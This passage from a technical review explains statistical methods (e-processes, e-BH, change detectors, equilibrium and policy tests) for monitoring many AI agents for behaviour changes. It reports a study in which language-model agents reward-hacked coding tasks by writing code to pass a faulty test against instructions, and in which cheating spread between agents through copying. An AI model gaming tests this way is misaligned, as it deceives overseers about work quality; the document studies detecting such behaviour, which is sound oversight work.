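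The same problem can affect a comparison with a reference copy. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) points out that most time-uniform methods assume a fixed order of observations, an assumption that fails when a treatment changes how soon outcomes arrive. If a new version of an agent takes longer over difficult tasks, its first results will come mainly from easy ones and make the new version look better than it is.

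Labels that never arrive are harmless if the operator decides in advance which actions will go unlabelled. Dubey and Huo's method places no bet on those actions, so the wealth stays the same. But if only dissatisfied users leave a rating, the ratings come from a selected group, and the monitor cannot correct for this without each user's probability of responding.

While waiting for labels, an operator can watch for changes in the inputs and the model's scores, but some changes affect neither. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated delays of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. Monitoring without labels detected every simulated change in the inputs, but no change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Similarly, if a company changes its refund policy, an agent's answers can become wrong even though the questions and answers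 look the same as before. Immediately reviewing a small random sample of answers would give the monitor some evidence of such a change before the other labels arrive.

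## Monitoring many agents at once

If a company runs 100 agents and tests each at $\alpha = 0.001$, the false-alarm limit for the whole group is much weaker than the limit for each agent. If the agents behave independently and none changes, the probability of at least one false alarm can reach $1-0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$. With 1,000 agents, it can reach 63%.

Dependence between the agents affects how false alarms cluster, but not their expected number. If all 100 agents always behaved identically, the probability of any false alarm would be at most 0.1%, but when one occurred, the operator would receive 100 at once. The expected number is at most 0.1 whether or not the agents are dependent.

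An operator can limit either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that at least one reported change is false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported changes that are false (the share is zero if nothing is reported). If a monitor correctly reports 19 agents and wrongly reports one, the false share is only 5%, but the report still counts as a family-wise error. When no agent has changed, every reported change is false, so both rates equal the probability of reporting anything. The FDR is more lenient only when some agents have changed. It makes sense for a list of agents that an employee will review, but the FWER is the better choice if an alarm suspends an agent.

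In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) distinguish a single change that affects several streams from separate changes that occur in different streams at different times. If all the agents run on one provider's model, a silent update could affect them all, and the operator may only need to know whether any agent has changed. If the agents have their own memories, tools and users, the operator needs to know which ones have changed, which usually takes more evidence.

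### Has any agent changed?

Suppose each agent takes one action per round, and a separate bettor bets against each agent's null hypothesis. As with one bettor's separate accounts, the average of the 100 wealths is also an e-process. This holds however the agents influence each other, as long as each wealth is a valid e-process given the shared record of all the streams. When the average reaches 1,000, the operator can conclude at $\alpha = 0.001$ that at least one agent has changed. If a single agent's breach rate rises from 2% to 6%, its own wealth has to reach about 100,000 to raise the average to 1,000, which takes about 430 rounds. According to *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024), no other symmetric way of combining e-values under arbitrary dependence improves on the average.

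If the same small change affects every agent, multiplying their wealths detects it much faster than testing one agent alone. When one agent's breach rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, a test of that agent alone needs about 11,700 actions to reach a wealth of 1,000. If all 100 agents change this way, the product of their wealths reaches 1,000 after about 117 rounds, because every round brings 100 observations. But each unchanged agent tends to shrink the product. With tickets designed for a rise to 6%, the product grows only if at least 42 of the 100 agents have changed.

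Multiplication also requires the agents' next actions to be independent of each other, given the shared record. Suppose, for example, that the 100 agents are copies that always act alike, with a normal breach rate of 2%. A shared breach then multiplies the product by $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. If the first breach comes within 25 rounds, which has a 40% probability, the product passes 1,000 and raises a false alarm.

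A bet on the average breach rate avoids this problem. Let $\bar X_t$ be the share of agents that break the rule in round $t$, and multiply a single wealth by

$$1 + \lambda(\bar X_t - 0.02).$$

If no agent has a breach probability above 2%, the expected value of $\bar X_t$ is also at most 2%, however the agents depend on one another, so this wealth is a test supermartingale. When 100 independent agents all move to 2.5%, the best bet on the average takes about 123 rounds, only slightly more than the product takes. Dependence makes $\bar X_t$ more variable and can slow detection, but it cannot cause extra false alarms. Betting on the average is slow to detect a change in a single agent. If one agent moves to 6%, the average rises only from 2% to 2.04%, which would take about 17,000 rounds to detect.

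### Which agents have changed?

The simplest way to identify changed agents is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of $K$ agents an equal share of $\alpha$. The monitor reports an agent when its wealth reaches $K/\alpha$. The probability that a given unchanged agent ever reaches this threshold is at most $\alpha/K$, so the probability that any unchanged agent does is at most $\alpha$, regardless of how the agents depend on one another. For 100 agents and $\alpha = 0.001$, the threshold is 100,000, and a rise to 6% takes about 430 actions to detect, compared with 258 for an agent tested alone.

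The e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule (e-BH), which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2022, lowers the threshold when several agents look suspicious. It can handle any collection of hypotheses, such as whether each player in a game still follows its expected strategy. The monitor sorts the wealths from largest to smallest and finds the largest number $r$ for which

$$\text{the } r\text{-th largest wealth is at least } \frac{K}{\alpha r}.$$

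It then reports the $r$ agents with the largest wealths. Suppose there are 100 agents, $\alpha = 0.001$, and the three largest wealths are 60,000, 45,000 and 34,000, with all others below 5,000. None reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 100,000. The second largest is below the threshold for two agents, 50,000. But the third largest exceeds the threshold for three agents, 33,333, so e-BH reports all three.

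The proof that this limits the FDR is short. If the list contains $r$ agents, each of them has a wealth $M_k$ of at least $K/(\alpha r)$, so $1/r$ is at most $\alpha M_k/K$. Each falsely reported agent adds $1/r$ to the false share of the list, and therefore

$$\text{false share} \ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{k \text{ unchanged}} M_k.$$

Each $M_k$ in the sum has an expected value of at most one, so if $K_0$ of the agents are unchanged, the FDR is at most $\alpha K_0/K$. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) states the same bound for e-processes that the operator can stop at any time, again under any dependence, provided they all share one record of information.

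If ten agents change together and their wealths all grow at the average rate, e-BH reports them when each wealth reaches 10,000, after about 344 actions instead of 430. If fifty change, it reports them after about 284. In practice the wealths of the changed agents differ widely. With ten changed agents, e-BH typically has five of them on its list after about 370 actions, and Bonferroni after about 430. Having all ten on the list at the same time takes roughly 750 actions with e-BH and 870 with Bonferroni.

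These delays use the same $\alpha$ for both rules, but an operator may accept a larger FDR than FWER. For a review list on which 5% of the entries may be false, ten changed agents each need a wealth of only 200, which takes about 198 actions to reach. If no agent changes, the probability of ever reporting one is still below 5%.

### Agents that copy one another

Agents often share a model, a tool or a memory, so a single fault can affect many of them at once. They also read each other's work, which can spread bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. They could honestly fail this test or report it. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the test, which its instructions forbade.

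When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the share of agents who cheated after seeing them in the record fell to 34%. The models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

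Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256, each containing one agent that always cheated. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule. In another experiment, cheating did carry over within a conversation. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

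If real agents copy each other like this, their changes will tend to come in clusters, which is when e-BH gains most over Bonferroni. Multiplying the agents' wealths would be unsafe unless the record includes everything that links their next actions. Copying also makes it harder to define normal behaviour for a single agent. Suppose a neighbour cheats at random before 2% of an agent's actions, and the agent breaks the rule with probability 44% right after such a cheat and 1% otherwise. Its overall breach rate is then 1.9%. The null hypothesis of "at most 2%, whatever happened before" is true given only this agent's stream, but false given both agents' streams.

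### When one agent's stream reveals another's next action

An e-process that is valid on an agent's own history can fail if the operator decides when to stop by looking at other agents. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, give an example with two streams of fair coin tosses, where the second stream shows the next toss of the first. A bettor on the first stream starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. The operator stops after the first toss if the second stream shows tails, and otherwise stops after the second toss. The four equally likely outcomes leave a wealth of 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, which exceeds the limit of 1 for a valid e-process.

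The operator would get the same kind of preview from a planning agent that logs each step before another agent carries it out. A neighbour's cheat in Vaid's networks would also give a preview, though less reliably. Timing can create one too if a monitor lines up the agents by action number and one agent works a day ahead of the others, because that agent's stream may then contain information from the others' future. Wang and colleagues warn about such asynchronous data. Updating all the wealths in order of clock time avoids the problem.

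Alarms for individual agents remain safe even with a preview. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches a threshold, so it does not matter how the operator chooses when to look. Bonferroni therefore works with e-processes that are valid only on each agent's own history. The average and e-BH depend on expected values at the moment of stopping, and these can be too high. In the worst case, according to Wang and colleagues, the FDR of e-BH rises by a factor of

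$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1K,$$

which is about 5.2 for 100 agents. An operator can restore the guarantee by dividing $\alpha$ by this factor, which adds about 62 actions to the delay in the running example.

Choe and Ramdas offer a more general repair, which also allows averaging. It applies a function called an adjuster to the highest wealth $m$ that the bettor has reached so far. They recommend

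$$A(m) = \frac{m - 1 - \log m}{(\log m)^2}.$$

The result is an e-process for any larger record of information, but a wealth of 1,000 then counts as about 21. If ten agents have changed, each would need a wealth of about 2.1 million to count as 10,000, which raises the delay from 344 to about 545 actions. For e-BH with 100 agents, dividing $\alpha$ by 5.2 clearly adds less delay.

Conformal test martingales, which rank each observation among earlier ones, can have this problem even with a single agent. Choe and Ramdas ran one on random zeros and ones with no change, and stopped it at the first five zeros in a row. This stopping rule uses the data as well as the ranks, and the average wealth over 10,000 runs was 1.39. An operator who averages a conformal test with another test of the same agent therefore needs to apply an adjuster first.

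No repair is needed if the agents' streams are independent. Wang and colleagues also prove that dependence within a round is harmless if the agents' responses, given their current inputs, do not depend on the past. Agents with memories or shared messages will often violate this condition. The operator can instead define the null hypothesis on the shared record from the start, as the claim that no agent's breach probability exceeds 2% given everything all the agents have done so far. The usual tickets are then valid for averaging and e-BH. An agent that copies its neighbours' cheats violates this null hypothesis even if its overall breach rate is normal, and most operators would want to know about it.

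### Why a finite run length conflicts with the false discovery rate

The calculations above assume that monitoring begins shortly before the change. After a long normal period, the operator needs one of the methods for late changes, such as an e-detector. Its guaranteed average run length is hard to combine with a limit on false discoveries, because any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case FDR of one, as Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*.

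To prove this, suppose no agent ever changes and the operator stops at the first report. If the expected time to that report is finite, it is certain to come eventually. Every agent it lists is unchanged, so the false share is 100%. This happens in every run, so the FDR and the FWER are both one. Raising the threshold only delays the false report.

A limit on the FDR at each fixed time does not solve the problem either, because operators usually act when a report appears rather than at a time chosen in advance. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested an older method of this kind, by Axel Gandy and F. Din-Houn Lau, on 100 unchanged streams with a limit of 5%. The FDR was close to 5% at times 100, 200 and 400, but it was 91% at the first report within 400 observations.

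### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to measure the error relative to how long the operator is prepared to wait. They call this measure error over patience (EOP):

$$\mathrm{EOP} = \sup_{\text{times of change}}\ \sup_{\tau}\ \frac{\text{error rate at } \tau}{E[\tau]}.$$

The error rate can be the FDR, the FWER or the expected number of false reports. The first supremum covers every combination of times at which the agents could change, including cases where some or all of them never do. The second covers every stopping time $\tau$ with a finite expected value, including those that depend on all the streams. If the EOP is at most $\alpha$, an operator who monitors for $B$ rounds on average has an error rate of at most $\alpha B$. To keep the FDR at or below 5% over an average of 20,000 rounds, the operator sets $\alpha = 0.05/20{,}000 = 0.0000025$.

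To meet such a limit, they run one e-detector per stream, such as a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and apply the e-BH rule to the values in every round. The threshold for a list of $r$ agents is again $K/(\alpha r)$. The proof also follows the one for e-BH, except that the statistic of an unchanged agent may now have an expected value as large as the expected number of rounds so far. If $\nu_k$ is the number of normal rounds before agent $k$ changes, this gives

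$$\mathrm{FDR}(\tau) \ \le\ \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E[\min(\tau,\nu_k)] \ \le\ \alpha\, E[\tau].$$

An agent counts toward the bound only until it changes, because reporting it after that is correct. The streams may depend on each other, but each e-detector must be valid on the shared record. The guarantee also implies an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$ when no agent changes.

The guarantee also covers some cases that an average run length leaves out. Suppose an operator waits until five agents are on the list, but at most two ever change. At least three of the five reports are then false, so the expected wait must be at least $3/(5\alpha)$. A single false report among true ones can come sooner, because the changed agents lower the threshold for the other agents. To limit the number of false reports instead of their share, the operator can use the Bonferroni version, which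 reports every agent whose statistic reaches $K/\alpha$. The expected wait for five false reports is then at least $5/\alpha$, however many agents have changed.

The FDR bound grows as monitoring continues. With the setting above, it reaches 50% after 200,000 rounds and gives no guarantee after 400,000. An operator who wants a limit that holds indefinitely can apply e-BH to the e-processes with weighted restarts. The table compares these two methods with a third, which divides each Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by the current round number $t$. All three use a target FDR of 5% among 100 agents, and the change from 2% to 6% comes after 10,000 normal actions. As before, the delays leave out money in other accounts and treat all changed agents as equally fast.

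| Evidence for each agent | When the 5% limit on the FDR holds | Delay if one agent changes | Delay if ten change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted restarts | At any stopping time, without end | 973 | 887 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, $\alpha = 0.05/20{,}000$ | At any stopping time up to round 20,000 | 655 | 568 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts divided by $t$ | At each round fixed in advance | 631 | 544 |

Each of these limits applies only to the list at the moment the operator stops, and an agent can leave the list before then if its wealth falls. If the operator instead suspends every agent as soon as it appears on the list and continues monitoring the rest, false suspensions can accumulate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas leave this case open, along with repeated changes in one stream. Bonferroni with weighted restarts does cover immediate suspension for the fixed group of 100, because it limits the probability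 that any unchanged agent ever reaches the threshold.

### Results on simulated streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the methods on 100 independent streams of normally distributed data with a standard deviation of one. They monitored for up to 400 observations with an error limit of 5%, and the mean of the changed streams rose by 0.5. The table shows the results of stopping at the first report, based on 3,000 runs per setting. The adjusted version of Gandy and Lau's method divides its error limit by 400.

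| Method | Any report when nothing changes | FDR if 50 streams change at time 101 | Correct entries in the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH on e-detectors | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.05 |
| Bonferroni on e-detectors | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.07 |
| Gandy and Lau, fixed times | 90.6% | 62.0% | 1.18 |
| Gandy and Lau, adjusted | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.75 |

Both e-detector methods made their first report about 30 observations after the change, since it takes only one stream that happens to trigger a report early. The adjusted method of Gandy and Lau took about 38. As monitoring continued, e-BH found the changed streams faster than Bonferroni. It needed 77 observations to list 80% of the 50 changed streams, compared with 112 for Bonferroni. When only ten streams changed, e-BH needed 85 and Bonferroni 104. Separate Shiryaev–Roberts monitors without a correction for the number of streams took 61 to 68 observations,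 but they raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without a change.

Methods that assume a schedule of changes can be faster if the schedule is right. One Bayesian method made its first report after 26 observations when the changes followed its assumptions, compared with 53 for e-BH. But it raised a false alarm in 95% of runs when nothing changed. The e-detectors also kept false reports rare in simulations with extreme values and correlated streams, and with counts that depended on earlier counts.

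Dandapanthula and Ramdas also measured how much longer it takes to identify which streams have changed than to detect that a change has occurred. They set several detectors to an average run length of about 1,000 on 50 streams. When the mean of 25 streams rose by 0.4, methods that only raise a general alarm took eight or nine observations, while e-BH took 27. The gap was smaller with five changed streams, where the general-alarm methods took 34 to 44 observations and e-BH took 44.

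### Agents that join and leave

A company often starts new agents and retires old ones, and it may replace any agent that a monitor reports. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) studies the same situation with sensors. Its method, SHEREF, keeps a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each sensor and updates it only in rounds when the sensor is active. In round $t$, the monitor reports $r$ sensors if their statistics are all at least $Kt/(\alpha r)$, where $K$ is the largest number of sensors that can be active at the same time.

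$K$ can be the largest number of sensors active at once, rather than the total number that ever take part. Each active sensor receives one new unit of money per round, so at most $Kt$ units enter in $t$ rounds. Unchanged sensors make no profit on average, so the expected total of their statistics is at most $Kt$, which is all the e-BH proof requires. A company that never runs more than 100 agents at once can therefore set $K = 100$, even if it replaces all of them every week. This argument requires each sensor's money to start when the sensor joins. The formula that Lee and colleagues print for their statistic also gives a new sensor credit for earlier rounds, which their proof does not cover.

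The choice of active sensors may depend on everything seen so far, including earlier reports, but it must not carry information about the next observation. A company that starts an extra agent only when a difficult task has arrived would break this condition if difficult tasks lead to more breaches and the limit on normal behaviour does not already allow for difficulty. The same rule for inactive rounds helps when the operator cannot review every agent in every round, because an agent without a review keeps its statistic. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that use the evidence so far to choose which streams to observe.

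Lee and colleagues simulated 100 active sensors over 30 rounds, replacing each reported sensor with one from a pool of 1,000. With a false discovery rate (FDR) limit of 10%, the highest FDR in any round was 1.3%. On average, changed sensors went unreported for a total of 466 sensor-rounds, compared with 826 and 1,368 for two older methods. A stronger variant reduced this total to 238, with a highest FDR of 8.1%, but it assumes that observations are independent over time and positively dependent across sensors.

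SHEREF limits the false discovery rate (FDR) only at times fixed in advance. When Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran it with a 5% limit on a fixed set of unchanged streams, the FDR was 0.15% at time 400 but 5.9% at the time of the first report, which depends on the data.

### Trials on language-model agents

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from outside AI. Dandapanthula and Ramdas used only simulated data, as did Lee and colleagues, while Choe and Ramdas used simulations and financial returns. Wang and colleagues give proofs and worked examples. The closest trial on language models is Li's monitor for changing judges, but its 30 parallel tests all apply to a single system. Vaid studied large groups of agents but did not try using a sequential test to detect the spread of cheating.

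Vaid's figures allow a rough calculation of what such tests could achieve. Each network had 191 agents to monitor, not counting the planted ones, and the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Suppose the operator had allowed a cheating rate of at most 2% and bet on the average with $\lambda = 40$. The first round would have multiplied the wealth by 4.6 and the last by 12.2. Since the share rose in every round, the wealth would have passed 1,000, the threshold for $\alpha = 0.001$, by the fourth round. Identifying the cheaters would have been much harder. At the same $\alpha$, the Bonferroni threshold for 191 agents is 191,000. Even a bet designed for a cheating rate of 44%, which multiplies the wealth by 22 each time an agent cheats, could have reached that threshold only for agents that cheated in all four rounds.

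## Testing whether interacting agents still follow an expected strategy

Two agents can each behave as before while the way they respond to each other changes. Suppose two agents exchange files, and each chooses format A or B for every exchange. At first, a shared schedule has them both choose A half the time and both choose B the other half. After an update, they choose independently with equal probabilities, so their formats match in only half of the exchanges. A test of how often each agent chooses A would not detect this change.

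*Betting on Equilibrium* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes two sequential tests for agents that interact repeatedly. The payoff test checks whether any agent could have earned more by always choosing some other action. The policy test checks whether an agent chooses its actions with prescribed probabilities. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a later version of the paper as *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*.

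### Nash equilibrium between two agents

Game theory describes an interaction by each player's possible actions and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. The payoffs in the table come from the main experiment of Gauthier and colleagues, applied here to the two file formats. Each cell lists the first agent's payoff, then the second agent's.

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
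|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses A | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| First agent chooses B | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.7 |

Both agents earn more when their formats match, but the first does best if both use A and the second if both use B.

A player's strategy assigns a probability to each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Both agents always choosing A is an equilibrium here, because switching to B alone would lower the first agent's payoff from 0.9 to 0.3, or the second's from 0.5 to 0.3. Both always choosing B is another equilibrium.

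There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the first agent chooses A with probability 5/7 and the second with probability 5/11. The first agent then earns 0.518 on average from either format and the second earns 0.414, so neither has a reason to prefer one format. The agents that choose independently with equal probabilities are not in equilibrium, because the second earns 0.425 on average and would earn 0.5 if it always chose B.

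### A bet on what another action would have earned

For each player $i$ and each alternative action $a'$, the payoff test compares the payoff the player received in round $t$ with the payoff that $a'$ would have earned against the same actions of the others:

$$X_t = u_i(a_{i,t}, a_{-i,t}) - u_i(a', a_{-i,t}).$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's payoff, $a_{i,t}$ the player's own action and $a_{-i,t}$ the actions of everyone else. A bettor who suspects that $a'$ would be better multiplies the wealth by

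$$1 - \lambda X_t, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so $X_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and the factor is never negative. In equilibrium no alternative action has a higher expected payoff, so $E[X_t] \ge 0$ and the expected factor is $1 - \lambda E[X_t] \le 1$. If the rounds are independent, the wealth is therefore a test supermartingale.

The next table follows a bettor with $\lambda = 0.5$ who suspects that the first agent should always choose A.

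| Round | Formats chosen | Payoff received | Payoff from A | $X_t$ | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 1.300 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1.300 |
| 3 | B, B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 4 | B, A | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 1.268 |

This bet is fair in the mixed equilibrium because, when the first agent chooses B, the second chooses A with probability 5/11 and B with probability 6/11, so the average difference is $(5/11)(-0.6) + (6/11)(0.5) = 0$.

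The monitor runs one such bettor for every action of every player and splits $\alpha$ equally among them. It raises the alarm when any bettor's wealth reaches the total number of actions divided by $\alpha$. If two agents each have two formats to choose from, there are four actions in total, so the threshold for $\alpha = 0.05$ is $4/0.05 = 80$.

The operator needs to know the payoffs but not which equilibrium the agents are in. As a result, the test raises no alarm if the agents move from one equilibrium to another, for example from always choosing A to always choosing B, even though this lowers the first agent's payoff from 0.9 to 0.7.

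### Delay and the smallest gain worth detecting

Let $\eta$ be the average gain per round that a player gives up by not switching to the alternative action. If the bettor spreads the money evenly over all values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, Gauthier and colleagues prove that the expected delay at a threshold $b$ is at most

$$\frac{12\left(\log b + \log(4/\eta) + \log(3/2)\right)}{\eta^2}.$$

The bound depends on the number of actions only through $\log b$, so doubling that number adds little to the bound. Halving the gain makes the bound more than four times as large.

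No single bound on detection time can cover every departure from equilibrium, because the amount a player could gain by acting differently may be arbitrarily small. Gauthier and colleagues illustrate this with two players who choose the same actions in every round, where one receives 0.5 but could have received $0.5 + \eta$. The wealth grows by a factor of exactly $1 + \lambda\eta$ per round. With the largest bet, $\lambda = 1$, the wealth passes 80 after 46 rounds if $\eta$ is 0.1, and after about 4,400 rounds if $\eta$ is 0.001. They therefore define the alternative hypothesis as a gain of at least a fixed $\eta$. The false-alarm limit doesn't depend on this choice.

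Agents that have learned their strategies are rarely in exact equilibrium, and an operator may not care about a gain of 0.001. To tolerate gains up to $\epsilon$, the bettor uses $1 - \lambda(X_t + \epsilon)$, with $\lambda$ at most $1/(1+\epsilon)$ so that the wealth cannot become negative.

### Results in a game with two actions

In the main experiment, the first player chose A with probability 0.85 instead of 5/7, and the second with probability 0.65 instead of 5/11. Either player could then have gained about 0.033 per round by always choosing A. Gauthier and colleagues used a fixed bet of $\lambda = 0.05$ and a threshold of 20, which limits the false-alarm probability to 20%. Over 300 runs, the alarm came after 1,765 rounds on average. When both players followed the mixed equilibrium, three of another 300 runs had a false alarm within 4,000 rounds.

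The bound above allows about 90,000 rounds for this case because it has to cover the least favourable payoffs, where the difference is always 1 or $-1$. Large bets are dangerous there, and the best constant bet is $\lambda = \eta$. In the experiment the difference is usually zero, because the players already choose A most of the time, so the bettor can safely bet more. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the wealth from betting against the second player would reach 20 after about 170 rounds.

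In the simulations, too, larger bets made detection faster in every setting as $\lambda$ rose from 0.05 to 0.4. False alarms became more common but stayed within the limits. At $\lambda = 0.4$ they occurred in 15.3%, 7.7% and 3.0% of runs, against limits of 20%, 10% and 5%. An operator who knows the payoffs can therefore calculate a good bet for the departures that matter most, or use a mixture, instead of settling for the cautious $\lambda = \eta$.

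Gauthier and colleagues also applied the e-BH rule, which lowers the threshold when several bettors have high wealth. With two bettors' wealth above 10, the rule raised the alarm before either reached 20, and it was about 1.15 times as fast on average.

In the first version of the paper, the procedure applied e-BH to the highest wealth each bettor had ever reached, so that a reported deviation would never leave the list. In general, this does not limit the false discovery rate at every stopping time, although Gauthier and colleagues claimed that it does. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* gives a counterexample with two true null hypotheses, where one wealth can double only when the other halves. Both start at $1/(2\alpha)$ with probability $2\alpha$, and at zero otherwise. The two wealths can both reach $1/\alpha$, but never at the same time, and a rule that uses the highest values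 counts both. In simulations this raised the false discovery rate to about $1.08\alpha$. The later version of Gauthier and colleagues' paper claims the limit only for the first alarm, and its proof uses the wealths at that moment.

### When the alarm points to the wrong players

A larger experiment shows how to interpret an alarm from the payoff test. Twenty agents played rock-paper-scissors, each against all the others. Fifteen chose each action with probability one third, as the equilibrium requires, and the other five chose rock 60% of the time. The monitor ran one bettor for each action of each player, 60 in total, so the alarm threshold at $\alpha = 20\%$ was $60/0.2 = 300$.

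Most alarms were for the 15 players who had not changed. Against opponents who choose rock too often, a player does better by always choosing paper. Under the game's payoffs, players who still mix evenly earn about 0.053 less per round than they could, and the five biased players each earn about 0.042 less. The payoff test correctly identifies players who could earn more, but they are not necessarily the ones who caused the change. An operator who suspended the flagged agents would mostly suspend agents that had behaved normally.

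The same thing happens between two agents in a mixed equilibrium. If only the first agent changes its probabilities, its expected payoff stays at 0.518, because both formats still give it that payoff. The second agent, however, could now gain by switching.

In 200 runs of rock-paper-scissors, the first alarm came after 2,025 rounds on average, or 1,248 with e-BH. Gauthier and colleagues shortened the delay by using the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most promising of the 60 combinations of player and action, then betting only on those ten from round 51. The averages fell to 1,438 and 802 rounds, including the first 50. This is valid because the rounds are independent and the bets use none of the data that guided the selection. However, the selection may miss the real deviations if 50 rounds are too few.

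### Checking an agent against a prescribed policy

In many interactions, an action also changes the situation the agents face next. For example, a football player who moves forward faces a different choice from one who waits. Game theorists call such an interaction a stochastic game, and player $i$'s policy gives the probability $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The payoff test is impractical here because working out the payoff of another action would require knowing every later state and response it would have led to.

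The policy test avoids this by assuming a known policy $\pi_i$ and asking only whether the player follows it. If the operator suspects that the player has moved to another policy $\pi'_i$, the wealth is multiplied in each round by the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{\pi'_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t)}.$$

If the player does follow $\pi_i$, the expected factor in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi'_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi'_i(a \mid s) = 1.$$

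This holds in every state, however the agents reached it, so rounds may depend on earlier ones. With one bettor per player, the threshold is the number of players divided by $\alpha$. The delay is roughly the logarithm of this threshold, divided by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, with each state weighted by how often the player visits it.

The policy test can be much faster than the payoff test. In the two-action game, the second player should choose A with probability 5/11 but now chooses it with probability 0.65. Each A multiplies the wealth by 1.43 and each B by 0.64. At $\alpha = 20\%$, the threshold for two players is 10. The policy test reaches it in about 30 rounds, compared with about 170 for the best payoff bet. In rock-paper-scissors, a bettor who suspects the right bias would need about 31 rounds to detect one of the five players who choose rock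 too often, and the test would raise the alarm for the player who had changed.

However, the result concerns compliance with one policy, whether or not that policy is an equilibrium. If two agents were told to use format A and both switch to B, the policy test rejects at once because they no longer follow their policy, even though they are still in equilibrium. An agent that follows a bad prescribed policy never violates the null hypothesis, even if every agent could gain by leaving that policy.

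In *Strategic Testing in Games*, Korakitis and Tzamos combine the two ideas. Their example is chess champion Magnus Carlsen's 2022 accusation that Hans Niemann had cheated. They compare a monitored player with a known strategy, set how often the audit may accuse an honest player, and limit how much more a player can win than an honest one would without being accused.

### Deviations that the operator cannot specify

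The operator seldom knows the new policy exactly. Gauthier and colleagues suggest a mixture, which divides the starting money among several suspected policies. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, estimate the new policy from the player's past actions instead. With $K$ possible actions, they estimate the probability of action $a$ after $t$ rounds as

$$\hat w_t(a) = \frac{N_t(a) + 1}{t + K},$$

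where $N_t(a)$ counts how often the player has chosen $a$. Suppose the first agent should choose A with probability 5/7 and has chosen it nine times in ten rounds. The estimate is 10/12, so another A multiplies the wealth by 1.17 and a B multiplies it by 0.58. Adding one to each count keeps the estimate above zero, so a single unexpected action can't take all the bettor's money.

Capitaine and colleagues prove a limit on the expected detection delay only for players who deviate in the same way in every round from the start. If a player follows the agreed policy for a long time and then deviates, the earlier actions make the estimate slow to change. Their alternative divides the rounds into batches of fixed length and compares the frequencies of actions in each batch with the agreed policy. This limits what a player can gain from any pattern of deviation, because following the policy in earlier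 batches no longer hides later deviations. But every batch adds another chance of a false alarm, so there is no limit on the probability of ever raising one.

### Grid soccer and a chase

Gauthier and colleagues tried the policy test in two simulated games. In grid soccer, an attacker carries a ball across a 5-by-4 grid while a defender, whose moves fail a quarter of the time, tries to stop it. They calculated an equilibrium policy for both players, then created a timid policy for the attacker that cuts the probability of moving towards the goal by 90% and splits the removed probability between retreating and waiting. The attacker used a mix of the two policies, with a share $\varepsilon$ of the timid one.

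The calculated equilibrium gave many actions a probability of zero. If an agent had taken one of these actions, the likelihood ratio would have become infinite and triggered the alarm immediately. The researchers therefore changed the prescribed policy so that every action had a probability of at least 1%.

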